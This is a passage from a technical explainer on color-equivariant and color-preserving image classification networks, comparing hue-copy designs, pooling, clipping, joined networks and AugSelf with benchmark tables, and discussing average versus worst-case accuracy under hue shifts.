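| Unripe tomato (100, 200, 40) | −20 | 130 | −110 | 130 |

The 120° shift moves the same three numbers one slot along. This always happens, because rotating the image has the same effect on a filter's response as rotating the filter the other way. If f is a pixel and ψ the filter's weights, then:

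(H f) · ψ = f · (H⁻¹ ψ)

Pooling keeps the 150 but not the slot it came from, so the network can no longer distinguish the first two pixels. This restores invariance, but only to steps of 120°. The unripe tomato lies 90° from the ripe one, between two steps, and its largest response is different.

The layer where the network pools also matters. A later filter might detect a fruit in the red slot beside a leaf in the green slot, while its copies detect a green fruit beside a blue leaf and a blue fruit beside a red leaf. A network that pools at the end can therefore still use the difference in hue between fruit and leaf, but one that pools in an early layer loses much of this information.

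### Flowers, cars and ImageNet

Lengyel and colleagues built color-equivariant versions of standard networks, using three hue copies and about as many parameters as the originals. They also built hybrids that pool after the first one, two or three stages (groups of layers) and continue with ordinary layers. The table gives accuracy in percent without color jitter. As before, the hue-shifted results are averages over fixed shifts around the whole color wheel.

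| Dataset | Ordinary, original | Fully equivariant, original | Two-stage hybrid, original | Ordinary, shifted | Fully equivariant, shifted | Two-stage hybrid, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers-102 | 66.79 | 68.18 | 68.38 | 13.41 | 33.33 | 33.32 |
| Stanford Cars | 76.54 | 76.22 | 77.06 | 55.59 | 67.16 | 68.17 |
| CIFAR-10 | 93.69 | 93.71 | 93.94 | 85.26 | 90.90 | 91.43 |
| CIFAR-100 | 71.28 | 71.37 | 72.20 | 47.01 | 59.04 | 62.11 |
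| ImageNet | 69.71 | 66.85 | 70.02 | 54.72 | 56.90 | 62.26 |

On the original images, the equivariant networks did about as well as the ordinary ones, except on ImageNet, where the fully equivariant version scored 2.9 points lower. The hybrid, which uses less of its capacity for color copies, avoided this drop. ImageNet's many classes may leave little capacity for those copies.

Equivariance raised accuracy on hue-shifted images in all five datasets, but the flower network still averaged only 33.33%. Its accuracy peaked at shifts of −120°, 0° and 120° and fell steeply in between. Color jitter gave much more protection, and an ordinary network trained with it scored 68.44% on the shifted flowers.

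The two methods worked best together on flowers, where the fully equivariant network with jitter scored 74.17% on the original images and 73.86% on the shifted ones. Jitter had to cover only the hues between the copies, and no hue is more than 60° from the nearest copy. In a separate test, this network showed no clear further benefit from hue settings above 0.2, a setting that allows shifts of up to 72°. On cars, the combination offered no advantage. It scored 79.79% on the original images, compared with 80.59% for the ordinary network with jitter.

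The robustness depends on the final pooling. When Lengyel and colleagues removed it from the flower network and passed all the slots to the last layer, the network became as sensitive to hue shifts as an ordinary one. The features still moved predictably between slots, but the last layer had learned to associate each flower with particular slots.

So the robust flower network didn't recognize a flower by its absolute hue, at least not across steps of 120°. It could still compare hues within a picture, and some evidence suggests that this helps. With jitter, the fully equivariant network scored 74.17% on the original flowers, compared with 71.72% for the two-stage hybrid, which pools earlier. Keeping the slots until late in the network also helped more on datasets where an ordinary network developed more color-selective neurons.

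CIConv, an earlier design with no color slots, did slightly better on flowers. It converts the picture into a form that changes little with the lighting. With jitter, it scored 75.05% on the original flowers and 75.66% on the shifted ones. But it scored only 42.27% on the original CIFAR-100 images, so its success on flowers doesn't carry over to every kind of picture.

### Computing cost and clipping

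Every color copy needs its own computation. A network with n copies and k-by-k filters needs n²/k² + n times as many multiplications at the same network width. For three copies and 3-by-3 filters, that is 9/9 + 3 = 4 times as many. The number of parameters grows by a factor of only n/k² + 1, or 1.33 in this example, because the copies share their weights.

Lengyel and colleagues narrowed their networks to keep the number of parameters about equal, which also saved some computation. A fully equivariant ResNet-18 still needed 10.32 billion multiply-and-add operations per image, and the two-stage hybrid needed 7.37 billion, compared with 3.59 billion for the ordinary network. Ten copies at full width would multiply the computation by about 21.

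More copies leave smaller gaps between the hues that the network treats alike. On flowers, they raised accuracy on both original and shifted images. But with any number of copies other than three, rotation can push colors outside the valid range. For example, a 90° rotation turns pure red, (255, 0, 0), into (85, 232, −62), and pixels can't have negative values. Clipping gives (85, 232, 0), and rotating that back by 90° gives (240, 57, 21) instead of the original red, so the equivariance is only approximate.

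With other numbers of copies, the flower network's peaks differed in height. Lengyel and colleagues traced this to clipping in the shifted test images, since rotating the colors without clipping made the peaks equal.

### Later color-equivariant networks

Yang, O'Mahony and Allen-Blanchette (2024), in *Learning Color Equivariant Representations*, attribute the clipping to the rotated filters instead, and avoid it by rotating the image's hues. Their network converts the image to hue, saturation and lightness, then processes several copies with shifted hues. The shift loses no information because hue is an angle and wraps around. With four copies, the features' deviation from exact equivariance was less than a thousandth of the older design's.

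The four-copy network was more accurate than an ordinary one on some original test sets and less accurate on others. It scored 79.6% on Stanford Cars, compared with 74.6% for the ordinary network, and 72.6% on photographs of pets, compared with 68.5%. On CIFAR-100 it scored 65.3%, compared with 68.0%.

Yang and colleagues credit the smaller equivariance error for their network's lead over the older four-copy network, but other differences between the designs must also have contributed. With three copies, neither design has a clipping problem, yet the newer one still led by 4.5 points on STL-10, a set of photographs in ten classes.

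They also extended the method to saturation, which doesn't wrap around. Adding 0.5 to a saturation of 0.8 reaches the maximum of 1, and subtracting 0.5 again gives 0.5. In their 2026 network, Yang and colleagues solved this by placing saturation on a circle. On a scale from 0 to 1, their formula amounts to:

saturation = 0.5 + 0.5 × sin θ

A saturation of 0.80 corresponds to an angle of about 37°. Four steps of 90° change it to 0.90, 0.20, 0.10 and then back to 0.80, without losing information. The equivariance is exact for steps around this circle, but even fading of a photograph is not such a step, so the guarantee doesn't cover it.

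The best evidence for this approach comes from color differences that arose naturally. Camelyon17 contains images of human tissue from five hospitals, which prepare samples differently, so the images differ in saturation. Yang and colleagues tested the networks on images from a hospital that was absent from training.

| Network | Accuracy at the new hospital |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 71.1% |
| Equivariant to hue | 72.5% |
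| Equivariant to saturation, 2024 design | 83.9% |
| Equivariant to saturation, 2026 design | 87.9% |
| Equivariant to hue and saturation, 2026 design | 79.1% |

Protecting against saturation changes raised accuracy by about 17 points, while protecting against hue changes hardly helped. Protecting against both gave lower accuracy than protecting against saturation alone, perhaps because the extra copies required a narrower network. An engineer therefore has to know which color property varies before choosing a design.

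Yang and colleagues tested networks on ordinary photographs with the saturation lowered by 0.5. On CIFAR-100, the saturation-equivariant network scored 58.7% on these images and the ordinary one 52.4%, but the equivariant network was 3.1 points less accurate on the original images. On Caltech-101, an ordinary network trained with AugMix scored 64.5% on the desaturated images and Yang and colleagues' best network scored 60.0%, although they claim a consistent advantage over other methods.

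Both later designs also pool before the final decision, but their slots contain color information until then. A 2024 experiment used the slots to sort CIFAR-10's car pictures by hue, which could not be done with an ordinary network's features.

### Joining two networks

A simpler way to keep color is to train two networks and give both sets of features to one classifier. Zini and colleagues combined a network trained with default color jitter, which is good at shape and texture, with one trained with their lighting-based Planckian Jitter, which keeps more color. Because this doubles the number of features the classifier receives, they also combined two networks trained with default jitter for comparison. The table gives accuracy on 224-pixel images.

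| Test set | One jitter network | Two jitter networks | Jitter and lighting networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 54.52% | 56.16% | 60.70% |
| Vegetables and fruit | 67.63% | 70.59% | 74.73% |
| Textures | 71.44% | 73.47% | 80.49% |
| Flowers | 93.16% | 93.13% | 93.99% |

On birds, joining the two kinds of network raised accuracy by 6.2 points. Simply having a second network accounted for 1.6 of those points, so the remaining 4.5 are a fairer estimate of what the different training contributed. On flowers, joining the networks helped only a little with large photographs but much more at 32 pixels, where the joined features scored 51.66%, compared with 30.00% for default jitter and 42.75% for Planckian Jitter.

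The method requires training and running two networks, which partly learn the same things. Zini and colleagues suggest training one network with both kinds of recoloring and reserving part of its features for each.

### Separate branches and a prediction task

Xiao and colleagues do something similar within one network by using separate branches. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2021) object in *Improving Transferability of Representations via Augmentation-Aware Self-Supervision* that this approach needs extra altered copies of every image. Their own method, AugSelf, uses the two copies that self-supervised training already makes.

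AugSelf adds a small module that looks at the features of both copies and predicts how their alterations differed. For color jitter, it predicts four differences, in brightness, contrast, saturation and hue. Suppose hue shifts can range from −36° to 36°, and the program rescales this range to run from 0 to 1. If it shifts one copy by 18° and the other by −18°, the values are 0.75 and 0.25, and the correct prediction is 0.5. The network can't make this prediction unless its features contain color information. The total loss is:

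L = loss for matching the two copies + λ × loss for predicting their differences

The constant λ sets the weight of the second task, and engineers discard the module after training. The two terms have opposite effects on how the features encode color, so the features contain both information that the alterations don't change and information about the alterations themselves.

Lee and colleagues trained a network without labels on STL-10 and then trained linear classifiers on its features.

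| Differences predicted | STL-10 | Flowers | Food |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.19% | 59.19% | 33.99% |
| Crop position and size | 85.98% | 62.05% | 35.68% |
| Color | 85.55% | 71.08% | 40.32% |
| Both | 85.70% | 72.18% | 41.58% |

Predicting color raised accuracy on flowers by almost 12 points and hardly changed it on STL-10. This is stronger evidence for the value of color than the results from the joined networks, because only the training task differs between the rows. The gain was smaller with a larger network trained on ImageNet photographs, where predicting both crop and color differences raised accuracy on flowers from 88.06% to 90.70% and lowered it on Stanford Cars by 0.7 points.

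AugSelf also seems to compare well with separate branches. Lee and colleagues cite a result in which a color branch raised accuracy on birds by 3.4 points, from 36.7% to 40.1%. AugSelf raised it by 4.8 points, from 32.2% to 37.0%, using the same basic learning method. But the starting points differ because the code for the branches wasn't public, and AugSelf predicted both crops and color, so we can't tell from these results which method keeps color better.

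### What each design guarantees

Only the equivariant designs guarantee anything exactly, and their guarantee applies to the final answer only after pooling.

| Design | Guarantee | Test images |
|---|---|---|
| Equivariant, all slots passed on | Features move between slots in a known way | Fixed hue shifts |
| Equivariant, pooled | Same answer at the copied hues | Fixed hue shifts, fixed or random changes of saturation and lightness |
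| Joined networks | None | Fixed set of simulated lights |
| Separate branches | None | Unaltered and corrupted photographs |
| AugSelf | None | Unaltered photographs |

Passing color on to the last layer gives an adversary a way to change the classifier's output. Suppose a tomato classifier adds a shape score of 1 to a color score of 2 and outputs "ripe" when the total is above zero. A hue shift that changes the color score to −2 lowers the total to −1, so the output becomes "unripe" although the shape score hasn't changed. The same can happen with joined networks, because even if a hue shift hardly affects the features from the jitter network, the classifier also uses those from the lighting network.

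Random hue rotations lowered the accuracy of Pach and colleagues' full bird classifier by about 10 points but did not lower the accuracy of its gray branch. AugSelf's features are probably vulnerable to hue shifts too. Lee and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the features to identify which of six orders an image's red, green and blue channels were in. Accuracy was 60.49% with AugSelf and 24.66% without it, compared with 17% for guessing. AugSelf's features therefore change clearly when the channels are reordered, and two of the six orders are exactly 120° hue shifts, one in each direction.

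Pooling removes this weakness for the copied hue shifts, but it discards any color signal that consists of such a shift. A pooled network with three copies can't distinguish a red ball from a blue one if their hues are 120° apart and they are otherwise identical. Pooling also doesn't guarantee invariance to a greenish lamp, which tints gray surfaces and so doesn't just rotate hue.

A network could pass on all its slots and still withstand color changes within a narrow bound, if its training included those changes. Such a network would most closely resemble the tomato classifier with a boundary at 50°, which uses color and tolerates small shifts. Lengyel and colleagues did not report testing this on photographs.

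### Fixed shifts and the worst shift

The main experiments on these designs used fixed or random color changes, or none, and did not search for the change most damaging to each image, so their results can be much better than the robust accuracy. Suppose a test applies nine hue shifts to every photograph, and the network classifies each photograph correctly at three of them. Its average accuracy is 33%, but its robust accuracy is 0% because an adversary can always choose one of the shifts that makes it fail. The fully equivariant network's 33.33% on hue-shifted flowers is also an average over hue shifts.

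Finding the worst hue shift for a pooled network with three copies would take fairly little computation. The network's output repeats every 120°, so a program that tests whole degrees needs only 120 versions of each photograph instead of 360. An attack like Laidlaw and Feizi's ReColorAdv would be a harder test because it can move the colors of the fruit and the leaves in different directions. A network that pools at the end may rely on the difference between those two hues, and its guarantee covers only shifts that leave this difference unchanged.
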